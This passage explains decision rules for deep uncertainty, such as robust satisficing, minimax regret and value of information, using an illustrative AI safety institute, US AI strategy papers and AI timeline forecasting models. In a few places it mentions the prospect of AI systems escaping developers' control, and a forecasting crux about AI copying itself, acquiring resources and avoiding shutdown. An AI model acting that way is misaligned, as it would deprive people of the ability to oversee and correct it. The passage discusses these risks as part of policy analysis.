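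Some philosophers respond by representing a person's beliefs with a whole set of odds, called imprecise probabilities. They often picture the set as a committee in which each member has definite odds. Suppose the institute's committee has three members, who put the chance of early arrival at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and divide the rest equally between middle and late arrival. The plans then have these expected values:

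| Chance of early arrival | Sprint | Build | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.6 | 7.2 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

Each plan has the highest expected value on one member's odds, so expected value no longer gives a single answer. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* describes a natural generalisation called maximality, which ranks one plan above another only if its expected value is higher on every set of odds. For this committee, maximality permits all three plans. A stricter rule, which permits a plan only if every member ranks it first, permits none. If the institute instead compares each plan's lowest expected value, it should choose Split, whose lowest is 6.4, against 4.6 for Build and 4.4 for Sprint.

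Mogensen and Thorstad object that such rules give one or two members too much power. Under maximality, a single member can keep Sprint on the list, however many colleagues disagree. The lowest-value rule judges each plan only by the member who rates it lowest. Mogensen and Thorstad interpret robust satisficing as a kind of approval voting, in which members vote for every plan they find good enough. If "good enough" means at least 6, Split gets three votes, Build two and Sprint one.

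Martin Starr's "domain criterion" of 1966, which RAND's researchers cite as an inspiration, works more like an ordinary election. Starr counted the odds under which each plan was the best, not merely acceptable. The two methods can disagree, as they do for the institute if its committee includes every possible set of odds and gives each the same weight:

| | Sprint | Build | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
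| Share of odds under which the plan is best | 25.4% | 58.3% | 16.3% |
| Share under which its expected value is at least 6 | 33.3% | 67.5% | 100% |

Mogensen and Thorstad defend approval voting by pointing to vote-splitting. If the institute listed three nearly identical versions of Build, each would be best under about 19% of the odds, and Sprint would win Starr's count with 25%. Split would still win the approval count. Planners can divide any plan into as many versions as they like, so a rule whose result depends on how they divide it is a poor guide.

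Approval voting is sensitive to the threshold instead. If the institute raised it from 6 to 8, Split would get no votes and Build would win with 36%. Build beats Split in a direct comparison under 58% of the odds, so a method that compared plans in pairs would choose Build whatever the threshold. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in the working-paper version of *Tough enough?*, call the existence of other voting methods the strongest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing. Even if approval voting is better than Starr's count, a method that needs no threshold may be better still.

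A more basic problem is that, if the statistician Leonard Savage was right, an institute that used equal weights to justify Split would be committed to odds that favour Build. Savage argued that anyone who assigns probabilities to several sets of odds has in effect chosen one set, their weighted average. Equal weights on every possible set average out to one third for each arrival date. At those odds, Build has an expected value of (1 + 8 + 12) ÷ 3 = 7, and Split has (6 + 7 + 7) ÷ 3, or about 6.7.

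Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible way around Savage's argument, which assumes that exactly one of the rival sets of odds is correct. Some philosophers deny this and say that when evidence is thin, even a perfectly rational person would have no precise odds. If they are right, a weight on a set of odds is not the probability that the set is correct, and there is nothing to average. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade, partly because researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist.

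Planners who count futures instead of sets of odds, as most users of Robust Decision Making do, cannot use the escape either. Exactly one future will happen, so equal weights on futures look very much like equal probabilities. The operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged in 1972 that their own robustness measure was equivalent to giving every possibility the same odds and scoring each outcome 1 if acceptable and 0 if not.

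Split reaches 6 in every future, so changing the weights on the futures cannot lower its score. The weights matter when every plan fails in at least one future, and planners who compare plans by counting successes should then state the odds they are using.

One reply is to accept the weights openly and set them higher for the odds that seem more credible. Judging plans by robustness then becomes a way of judging them by expected value. This is reasonable for a single planner who finds some forecasts more convincing than others. But a board that disputes the odds will probably dispute the weights too, and its members may be tempted to pick weights that support the plan they already like.

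Thorstad has since defended the methods on more practical grounds. In *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, he argues that they are rules of thumb for organisations. Most such rules that researchers have studied fit one firm or industry. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, his summary for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, gives the example of a rule that Cisco uses only to decide whether to acquire a company. He argues that Robust Decision Making suits a much wider range of decisions. A rule of thumb can be useful without being correct in every case, but planners need evidence that it works. Mogensen and Thorstad had pointed out that nobody can yet observe the long-run effects of policies chosen this way, though some results of a three-year plan appear soon enough to check.

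Another argument for robustness comes from engineering. Engineers make a bridge stronger than their calculations require because they may have left something out of the calculations. Similarly, a plan that is satisfactory in every future the planners considered may be more likely to survive one they missed. Mogensen and Thorstad mention a version of this argument without endorsing it. The argument is plausible only if the unforeseen futures resemble the foreseen ones in some way that matters to the plan.

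The institute has reason to weigh robustness against expected value only when its board can't narrow down the odds. If the board trusts its odds of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, choosing Split would give up 17% of the expected benefit and gain nothing. But if members are divided between 0.2 and 0.6, Split gives them a plan they can all accept in return for that loss.

Robust satisficing needs a second step in either case. Suppose someone improved Split so that it earned 7, 8 and 8 at no extra cost. Both versions would reach the floor of 6 in every future, so the floor alone would give no reason to prefer the improved one. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating the floor as a necessary condition and then choosing among the remaining plans on other grounds, starting by dropping any plan that another one beats.

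### When an extra plan changes the answer

Regret compares each plan with the best one on the list, so adding a plan can change the ranking of the others. Suppose a board member proposes Academy, a doctoral school that would earn nothing in the early and middle futures and 18 in the late one. The best late payoff rises from 12 to 18, and the regrets become:

| Plan | Early | Middle | Late | Largest regret |
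|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 0 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Build | 9 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Split | 4 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Academy | 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

Under minimax regret, the institute should now choose Build, even though nothing about Build or Split has changed and the institute is not going to choose Academy. A board member who wanted Build could propose Academy just to get this result.

Mogensen and Thorstad think this is a good reason to use a fixed floor instead. With a floor of 6, Split is still the only plan that succeeds in every future, with or without Academy. They add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. Runaway warming that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it, but the regret would then be zero.

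RAND's researchers prefer regret because decision makers want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. A better argument is that a fixed floor sometimes can't help choose between plans. If every plan earned 3 or less under early arrival, all of them would miss a floor of 6, and the institute couldn't tell from the floor which one coped best. Regret would still separate a plan that earned 3 from one that earned 0.

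A planner can use the floor to rule out plans that would do unacceptably badly, and regret to see where a surviving plan misses a large opportunity. Before relying on regret, the institute should remove any plan it could not carry out, then repeat the calculation, leaving out each remaining plan in turn. If the answer keeps changing, minimax regret has not settled which plan to choose.

### When an extreme future decides

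Another weakness of the best-worst-case rule is that one very unlikely future can determine which plan it selects. Suppose the board adds a future in which a financial crisis takes away most of the institute's funding. Neither half of Split is large enough to survive, so Split earns 0, while Sprint earns 3 and Build earns 1. The lowest payoffs are now 2 for Sprint, 1 for Build and 0 for Split, so the rule selects Sprint, the plan with the lowest expected value on the institute's original odds. It would select Sprint even if the crisis had a one-in-a-million chance.

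Minimax regret works better in this example. The best payoff in the crisis is 3, so Split's regret there is only 3, and its largest regret is still 5. But minimax regret doesn't take probability into account either, so an equally unlikely future in which Split fell 20 short of the best plan would rule it out.

Mogensen and Thorstad raise a related objection to rules for imprecise probabilities that use only a plan's lowest and highest expected values. Two tax policies might perform about equally at both extremes, while one does much better under all the moderate assumptions in between. Such a rule would rate them as nearly equal, and could even favour the worse policy because of a tiny advantage at one extreme.

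Dropping unlikely futures from the table solves the problem, but it requires a judgement about odds. Someone has to decide to leave out a one-in-a-million crisis and keep a one-in-twenty one. People who disagree about whether the chance of early arrival is 0.2 or 0.6 may still agree on this, because it is a much coarser judgement.

The worst case deserves special weight when it is permanent. If a country loses a nuclear war, or humanity loses control of its AI systems, it may not get the chance to write another plan, the way an institute can after three bad years.

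### The rules in American AI strategy

National strategies for AI seldom name a decision rule, but their arguments usually imply one. The simplest is to decide which forecast is right and do what would be best if it came true. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, divides American strategists into those who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most mental tasks) very soon, those who expect AI to spread slowly from sector to sector, and those who expect a repeat of the dot-com bubble. He argues that near-term American strategy should align with one of these views, and that the country should pursue AGI with all its effort if the first is right. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* supports the second view and recommends a national strategy for spreading AI through the economy. Both are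 expected-value arguments that assign nearly all the probability to one future.

The RAND paper *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) sets out six archetypal strategies as starting points for a fuller one. A summary written by ChatGPT and published by Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, gives the aim and main risks of each. The second column below states the assumption that each aim seems to need, and the third gives the likely harm if that assumption is wrong.

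| Strategy | What it seems to assume | Cost if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the lead in AI technology | Rivals cannot quickly copy American advances | The country pays for a lead that open models soon erase |
| Spread AI through the domestic economy | Adoption matters more than invention | A rival with much better AI gains a military or economic advantage |
| Become the hub of the world's AI networks | Other countries will accept depending on American chips and cloud services | Customers turn to subsidised Chinese systems, and the infrastructure loses money |
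| Make AI safe at home | Regulators can measure safety, and other countries will follow | American progress slows while danger continues to grow abroad |
| Share the benefits among Americans | Public trust is a main source of national strength | Spending rises without improving security, and distrust may persist anyway |
| Share the benefits with the world | Generosity wins lasting partners | China wins the partnerships despite the expense |

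Like Sprint and Build, each strategy pursued alone does very well in some futures and poorly in others. Sullivan and Feldman make this point about the first and third strategies in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. People who put the frontier first assume that breakthroughs compound and are hard to copy, while people who put exports first often assume the opposite. If the United States acted on the wrong assumption, it would waste resources and could lose its lead.

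Mazarr and Agachi conclude with several "no-regret" steps that a government could begin before choosing between the six. A no-regret step should be worthwhile in every future, which is a very demanding form of robustness. Mazarr has elsewhere recommended steps that seem to fit. The RAND newsletter *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power* lists several of them, including better AI skills across society, reforms to reduce bureaucracy, and more AI expertise in government, which would help whether AI progress is fast or slow.

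In the sense used in the institute's table, though, almost no step has zero regret, because in some futures the money and officials' time would have been better used elsewhere. A ten-year skills programme is a poor use of scarce attention if AI automates most of those skills within two years. "Low-regret" would be more accurate, and a planner should ask what the step displaces. Small steps that suit every future can also become a way to avoid large, divisive choices. If early arrival is likely, a government that has taken only uncontroversial steps may have done far too little.

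Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, come closest to the best-worst-case rule. They think an all-out race to AGI is dangerous because each side expects whoever gets there first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, they want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an enemy's AI-enabled forces. Their aim is to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

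The strategy assumes that a country can withstand a rival's success. If the first country to build AGI gained an overwhelming advantage, a resilient runner-up could lose everything, and the money spent on resilience would have been better spent on winning. The strategy also does not change the pace of development, so it would do little about an AI system that escaped its developers' control because they had hurried. If AGI is decades away, less of the spending would be wasted, since protected infrastructure and better defences would still be useful against ordinary attacks.

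There is also an economic argument for resilience. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life, and argues that countries should compete on the benefits of AI minus the losses from accidents and misuse. Suppose, for illustration, that one country earns 10 a year from advanced AI and loses 5 a year to accidents, while a more careful rival starts two years later, also earns 10 a year, and loses only 2. After t years, the first has gained 5t and the second 8(t − 2), so the careful country moves ahead after a little over five years.

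Jackson presents resilience as a hedge and tests it in four scenarios, from great abundance to severe damage. This approach is close to satisficing over many futures, but all four scenarios assume AI brings large benefits, so they do not test how the strategy would do if AI disappoints. The argument also fails if the leader can use its two-year lead to shut everyone else out. If accidents turn out to be rare and do little damage, the careful country will have protected itself unnecessarily and may never make up the lost two years.

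*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) argues that leaders should prepare now for the hardest AI crises, whether or not they expect one, and identify practical steps that would reduce the danger. Chorev and Predd observe that American leaders could see many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the most challenging forms those trends could take. Each event then overturned an administration's strategy. Their argument is more moderate than the best-worst-case rule that the title suggests. It uses bad futures to test and improve a plan, as Robust Decision Making does, and leaves open how much weight those futures should have in the final choice.

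Taken literally, the advice in the title does not identify a plan, because there is more than one worst case. The United States should speed up if the worst case is that China builds AGI first, but slow down if it is that a hurried developer loses control of its AI. Speeding up to prevent the first makes the second more likely. Even moderate preparation takes money and attention, and a rival may mistake it for preparation to attack.

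In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) proposes a rule that avoids some of these problems. National leaders have special duties to their own citizens, but transformative AI also creates a duty to prevent grave harm to people of any nationality. Cibralic argues that the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible outcome should limit which strategies are permissible, and that leaders may weigh their own country's interests only within that limit, rather than simply balancing the two duties.

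This rule rejects any plan that falls below a floor in any of the futures, then chooses among the rest by expected value. With a floor of 2, for example, the institute would reject Build, which earns only 1 in the early future, and choose Split over Sprint. With a floor of 1, it would keep all three plans and choose Build. For a government, the floor has to include a probability, because every strategy, including doing nothing, carries some chance of catastrophe. Leaders who disagree about whether a strategy's risk is 1% or 10% would have to settle that before they could say whether a 5% limit permits it.

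## Measuring which assumptions the choice depends on most

The assumption that planners are least sure of may have little effect on their decision. On its original odds, the board of the AI safety institute gives early arrival of AI a 20% chance and thinks middle and late arrival equally likely. Its uncertainty between middle and late arrival doesn't affect its choice, because Build is the best plan in both cases. The board is 80% confident that AI will not arrive early, but Build is the worst of the three plans if that belief is wrong. Planners can list their assumptions through discussion, but they need to calculate how much a choice depends on each one.

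### Where the choice switches

A switching value is the value of an uncertain quantity at which the preferred plan changes. Let q be the chance of early arrival, and divide the rest equally between middle and late. The payoffs the board has already estimated then give these expected values (all of the institute's figures are still illustrative):

Build: q × 1 + (1 − q) × (8 + 12) ÷ 2 = 10 − 9q

Split: q × 6 + (1 − q) × 7 = 7 − q

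Sprint: q × 10 + (1 − q) × (4 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3 + 7q

Build and Split are equal when 10 − 9q = 7 − q, which gives q = 0.375. Split and Sprint are equal when 7 − q = 3 + 7q, which gives q = 0.5. The institute should choose Build if q is below 0.375, Sprint if it is above 0.5, and Split in between.

Two board members who put q at 0.05 and 0.35 should both vote for Build, even though their estimates differ by a factor of seven. Members at 0.35 and 0.4 should vote for different plans, but the choice between those plans matters little, because at q = 0.4 Build is only 0.2 behind Split. Disagreement matters more when estimates are far apart and on opposite sides of the switching values. For example, Ord's 10% favours Build, while the AI Futures Project's November forecast probably implies a q above 0.5, which favours Sprint.

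Payoffs have switching values too. At q = 0.2, Build leads Split by 1.4. Late arrival has a weight of 0.4, so Build's late payoff would have to fall by 1.4 ÷ 0.4 = 3.5, from 12 to 8.5, for Split to catch up. Early arrival has a weight of only 0.2, so Build's early payoff would have to fall by 7, from 1 to −6. A payoff of −6 would mean that training researchers had done serious harm, so the board doesn't need to settle whether the early payoff is 1 or 2. It should examine the late payoff more closely if 8 is realistic.

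### What it is worth to find out

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing instead of after. If the institute could learn the arrival period in advance, it would choose Sprint for early arrival and Build otherwise. At q = 0.2, that is worth

0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.4 × 12 = 10

Without perfect foresight, the institute's best plan is Build, with an expected value of 8.2. Perfect foresight is therefore worth 1.8, and the institute should not give up more than that in money or delay to get it. At q = 0.4, the best plan is Split, with an expected value of 6.6, and the value of perfect foresight rises to 3.4.

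All of this gain comes from learning whether AI will arrive early. Once the board knows that it won't, Build is the best plan in both remaining periods, so learning which one to expect adds nothing. If the board instead learned only which of those periods to expect if AI doesn't arrive early, without learning whether it will, the information would be worth 0.1 at q = 0.2, because an answer of "middle" would put Split ahead of Build, by 6.8 to 6.6.

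Suppose a study could predict whether arrival will be early, and would be right 80% of the time whether or not arrival is early. At q = 0.2, the probability that it predicts early arrival is 0.32, and that result would raise the board's q to 0.5. The opposite result would lower q to about 0.06. The expected value of choosing after the study is 8.52, which is 0.32 more than choosing without it and less than a fifth of the gain from perfect foresight.

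A study that was right 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because even a report of early arrival would raise q only to 0.27, and the board would still choose Build. In this example, a study can change the decision only if it is right more than about 71% of the time.

### Models with many inputs

Planners can do these sums by hand for three plans and three futures. A simulation may have dozens of uncertain inputs, and planners usually start by changing one at a time while holding the rest at their best estimates.

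Changing one input at a time can make a plan look safer than it is. If the board raises q from 0.2 to 0.3, Build still beats Split, 7.3 to 6.7. If the board instead keeps q at 0.2 and lowers Build's late payoff from 12 to 9, Build still wins, 7.0 to 6.8. But if the board makes both changes, Build falls to 6.25 and Split wins with 6.7. This method also can't detect interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

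Variance-based methods vary all the inputs together and measure how much each contributes to the spread of results. The standard measures are Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The basic one is:

first-order index = variance of the expected result once the input is known ÷ total variance of the result

At the board's original odds, Build's payoff has a mean of 8.2 and a variance of 16.16. Its expected payoff is 1 if AI arrives early and 10 if it doesn't, and the variance of those two expectations is 12.96. The first-order index of early arrival is therefore 12.96 ÷ 16.16, or 80%. Whether arrival is middle or late has an index of 16%. The remaining 4% is an interaction, because that distinction matters only if AI doesn't arrive early. A "total" index includes an input's interactions, which raises the two figures to 84% and 20%.

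These indices measure how much each assumption affects a plan's results, which is different from how much it affects the choice between plans. Whether arrival is middle or late accounts for up to a fifth of the variance in Build's payoff, but learning which it will be is worth at most 0.1 to the board. Calculating the indices for the difference in payoff between two plans gives more information about the choice. Planners still have to give every input a probability distribution, and under deep uncertainty people dispute those distributions.

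Scenario discovery is the step in Robust Decision Making that finds what a plan's failures have in common. Analysts mark each of thousands of simulated runs as a success or a failure, and a search program looks for a short description that captures most of the failures and few of the successes, such as "AI arrives within three years and other funders cut their grants". Analysts judge the description by two measures:

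coverage = failures that fit the description ÷ all failures

density = failures that fit the description ÷ all runs that fit the description

Suppose Build fails in 200 of 1,000 runs. The description above fits 180 runs, of which 150 are failures, so its coverage is 75% and its density is 83%. Without the condition about other funders, the description fits 400 runs, of which 190 are failures. Coverage rises to 95%, but density falls to 48%, so Build succeeds in just over half of the runs that fit the description. Analysts choose the runs to cover a wide range of futures, not to match how likely each one is, so density is not the probability that the plan will fail.

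Robalino and Lempert's study of carbon taxes came before these search programs but used similar reasoning. They simulated 1,611 futures of an economy with 30 uncertain inputs. All the futures matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000, yet their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Robalino and Lempert quickly ruled out both doing nothing and using subsidies alone, which left the tax alone and the tax combined with subsidies.

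Of the 30 inputs, the researchers then concentrated on the five most strongly correlated with mid-century emissions. Four of these affect how easily new energy technology spreads, and the fifth is the damage from climate change. The researchers plotted each policy's regret for all ten pairs of the five inputs. In every plot, the combined policy had little regret even where the tax alone did better.

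This selection could have missed an input that affected the choice of policy but not emissions. The researchers therefore had a program search the inputs they had not examined for futures that would overturn their conclusion. The program ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found no such futures.

### What drives the forecasts of AI

Forecasters have applied some of these methods to their own models of AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how AI will automate coding and then the rest of AI research. Its original version extrapolated METR's time horizon until AI could replace a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo preferred a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, because he expected AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. When he changed only this assumption, so that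 all doublings took the same time, his forecast moved five years later, to 2034.

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa criticised the AI Futures Model for depending heavily on one of its 33 inputs. This input controls how quickly the doublings speed up, and Kwa found that changing it alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

The reason is partly arithmetic. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, an infinite number of doublings takes only ten times as long as the first. Kokotajlo was also unsure what task length AI would need, and asked whether one month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. To illustrate, suppose AI can now complete 40-hour tasks and the first doubling takes four months:

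| Task length needed | Wait if every doubling takes four months | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 8 months | 8 months |
| 100 years of work | 49 months | 29 months |
| Any length | Forever | 40 months |

The two trends are the same in the near future, so data that could distinguish them arrive late. In the model behind *AI 2027*, accelerating trends of this kind had 40–45% of the weight, and the forecast hardly changed with the length of task that AI could already do.

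By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had accepted that the method had huge weaknesses. They gave the most weight instead to coding uplift, the number of times faster that engineers work with AI than without it. In the simplest version, the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Reaching the required uplift takes log₂ 19, or 4.25, doublings, so the wait is about 21 months. The table changes one input at a time, using other values that Lifland and colleagues discuss.

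| Input changed | Months to go |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 |
| Present uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from an adjusted trend in those surveys | 15 |
| Required uplift of 32, from the full model | 25 |

The group has since moved its forecasts earlier, so the differences between the rows are now more useful than the dates they imply. Present uplift matters most, and researchers can measure it with experiments, which is an improvement on a forecast that depended on the shape of a curve years beyond the data. The inputs also interact. An extra month of doubling time adds about four months to the wait if present uplift is 2, but nine months if it is 1.04.

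Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on uplift, company revenue and time horizons all gave roughly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods shared the rest of the model and the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing them, but acknowledged they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

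Kwa built an alternative with eight inputs in about 15 hours. It assumes that people do whatever AI cannot, and that the automated tasks never hold them up. Automation then multiplies the labour available for research:

labour multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − share of research tasks automated)

Automating half the tasks is like doubling the research staff, and automating 99% is like having 100 times as many people. Research speeds up much less, because it also depends on computing power. With Kwa's inputs, 100 times the labour makes research at most about five times as fast if computing power stays the same. The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032. Kwa then varied each input in turn while drawing the others at random from their ranges. The only two inputs with a large effect were how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to automate more of the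 work. A high value for either one delays the median by a few years. Dates after 2036 generally required high values for both.

Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The analysis can't show how likely a stall is. Every run uses the same path for the growth of computing power, so no run includes a year in which companies stop being able to build more data centres. A planner worried about a collapse in AI investment would learn nothing about that risk from the sensitivity chart.

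Older models have had less scrutiny. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents results from 10,000 random combinations of inputs, but describes its analysis of which inputs matter most as superficial.

### Questions that would change forecasters' minds

People who disagree may have no shared model whose inputs they could vary. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has looked for questions that would bring such people closer to agreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a spring 2023 project that brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general forecasting questions. All the participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction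 or an unrecoverable collapse.

The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

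The participants also proposed cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their forecasts. The researchers scored each question by how much its answer would be expected to change one person's belief, and by how much it would be expected to change the gap between two people. One of their examples is a concerned person who puts the risk at 25%. A question has a 20% chance of being answered yes, which would lower that person's estimate to 6.2%, while a no would raise it to 29.7%. The average is still 25%, as it has to be:

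0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

At least half the people in each group had a question that was about 5–10% as informative as being told for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

The best question for bringing the groups closer together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A yes would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration, while a no would reassure the concerned group. Even so, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. AI's near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were not strong cruxes.

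In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find more informative forecasting questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would affect their forecast of human extinction. Among questions due for an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The most informative question overall was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. It was 6.3% as informative as knowing whether humanity would go extinct, compared with 0.3% for the best of the popular questions.

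These are eight people's estimates of how they would react to events that have not happened, and nobody knows whether they would react that way. The question about large-scale deaths is also useless as an early warning, because we learn the answer only after the disaster.

A planner also needs to score questions by their effect on decisions, because an answer can change beliefs a great deal without changing any decision. Suppose the institute's q is 0.2 and the answer to a question is equally likely to move it to 0.1 or 0.3. Build is the best plan at both values, so the answer is worth nothing. If q is 0.35 and the answer would move it to 0.3 or 0.4, the change in belief is half as large, but the answer is worth 0.1 because the institute would choose Split at 0.4. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought that a 1% risk and a 25% risk called for the same policy response. If that is right, a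 government could act without resolving the disagreement between those estimates.

Another difficulty is that the two sides may not think in terms of the same questions. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* criticises the Forecasting Research Institute's approach on these grounds, arguing that people often disagree because they see the world differently. The results partly support this criticism, since the questions that mattered most were mostly about alignment for the concerned group, and about lethal technologies and AI seeking power for the sceptics.

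Settling which expert is right would also leave some uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Suppose the institute's board thinks the right q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6. Its average is 0.35, so it would choose Build, with an expected value of 6.85. If it could learn which forecaster to trust before choosing between Build and Sprint, the expected value would rise to 8.15. That gain of 1.3 is about 40% of the 3.15 it would gain from knowing the arrival period itself.

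### Robust Decision Making for AI, and models with the wrong structure

Nobody seems to have published a full Robust Decision Making analysis of an AI policy. Supporters of such an analysis have proposed simulations in which governments, companies and users each follow their own rules, and have sketched how to test policies in tens of thousands of futures, but they have not yet produced a working model with results.

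This kind of analysis needs a list of uncertainties, a list of possible actions, measures of success, and a model that connects them. When the subject is AI, the model is the hardest part. Robalino and Lempert could reject any simulated future that failed to reproduce fifty years of economic history. Kwa doubts that anyone can test a model of automated AI research this way, because AI automated very little of that research before 2025.

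The nearest substitutes are forecasting models. The August version of Lifland and colleagues' AI Futures Model simulates the training of the leading AI system, so they can estimate the effect of a law reducing the computing power available for that training. This is a step towards testing policies, though only of one kind. Epoch AI recommends GATE, its model of the whole economy, mainly for studying general patterns and warns that its numerical predictions are much less reliable.

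Such a model can badly mislead planners if its structure is wrong, because they can vary only the inputs it has. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt the model behind *AI 2027*, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved about five years later on comparable assumptions, from January 2027 to December 2031. The project attributes about one year to new estimates for existing inputs, another to slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and a third to accounting for the computing power that experiments need. The other two years came from reducing the effect of early automation. The old model's builders had unknowingly assumed that software progress never gets harder, and the model also contained a bug.

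No sensitivity analysis of the old model would have revealed these mistakes, because none of its inputs represented them. Even 10,000 successful runs would have tested a policy only in futures that shared the same errors.

Planners can reduce this danger by treating the model's structure as another assumption and testing their plan with models that different people built differently. If the AI Futures Model and Kwa's simpler one both put the institute's q below 0.375, the board can choose Build without deciding which model is better. If they put q on opposite sides of 0.375, the choice depends on how to model AI research, and more precise inputs won't settle it.

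Forecasters also adjust for mistakes they can't identify. In December 2025, the model's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers was late 2030. Lifland set his own median at mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and shortages of training data, and gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027. Less than a year later, he expected a more advanced milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. An allowance for unknown errors should widen a forecast in both directions. For the institute, this means checking the switching value on each side of its best estimate, including the side that looks unlikely under its model.

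## Deciding in advance what evidence will change the plan

The AI safety institute's board knows it should switch from Build to Split if the chance of early arrival passes 37.5%. But nobody can observe that chance, and a member who likes Build can always estimate it at 35%. Moving staff also takes months, even after everyone agrees. The board needs to decide in advance which indicators it will watch, at what levels it will act, what it will do and who will do it.

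A signpost shows whether an assumption is holding. Each signpost needs a trigger, which is the level at which planners take an action they agreed on in advance. The table illustrates this for the AI inspectorate due to open in January 2030.

| Assumption | Signpost | Trigger | Action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inspectorate can hire engineers at civil service pay | Share of engineering posts filled within three months | Below 60% for two quarters running | Move to a higher pay scale that the treasury has already approved | Head of personnel |
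| Foreign companies will give inspectors access to their models | Signed access agreements with the five leading companies | Fewer than three by January 2029 | Stop government purchases from companies that have not signed | Head of procurement |
| Inspectors can judge a model by the reasoning it writes out | Share of a fixed set of hard problems that the best model solves without writing out its reasoning | 30% | Start a programme to develop other tests | Chief scientist |

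Two people who want opposite answers should be able to look at the same figures and agree on whether the plan has reached a trigger. The person named to respond also needs the authority and money to act, or reaching the trigger will only start a discussion.

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends that such triggers take effect automatically in public bodies. Senior officials would approve the thresholds, and crossing one would lead to tighter access controls, independent review, more human oversight or a suspension. Xavier warns that agencies where nobody clearly holds these responsibilities tend to swing between using AI too little and experimenting without control. The proposal draws on other reports and has not itself been tested.

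Kolt and colleagues see advantages in leaving regulators more discretion, because detailed rules cannot anticipate everything a complex system might do. They note that the EU's AI Act does not specify what information would lead the EU to add a use of AI to its high-risk list, and they don't think this is necessarily a defect. Triggers miss whatever the planners failed to imagine, but discretion makes it easy to put off an unwelcome decision. It therefore seems best to set triggers for the assumptions the plan already lists and keep a general power to act for everything else.

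### Choosing what to watch

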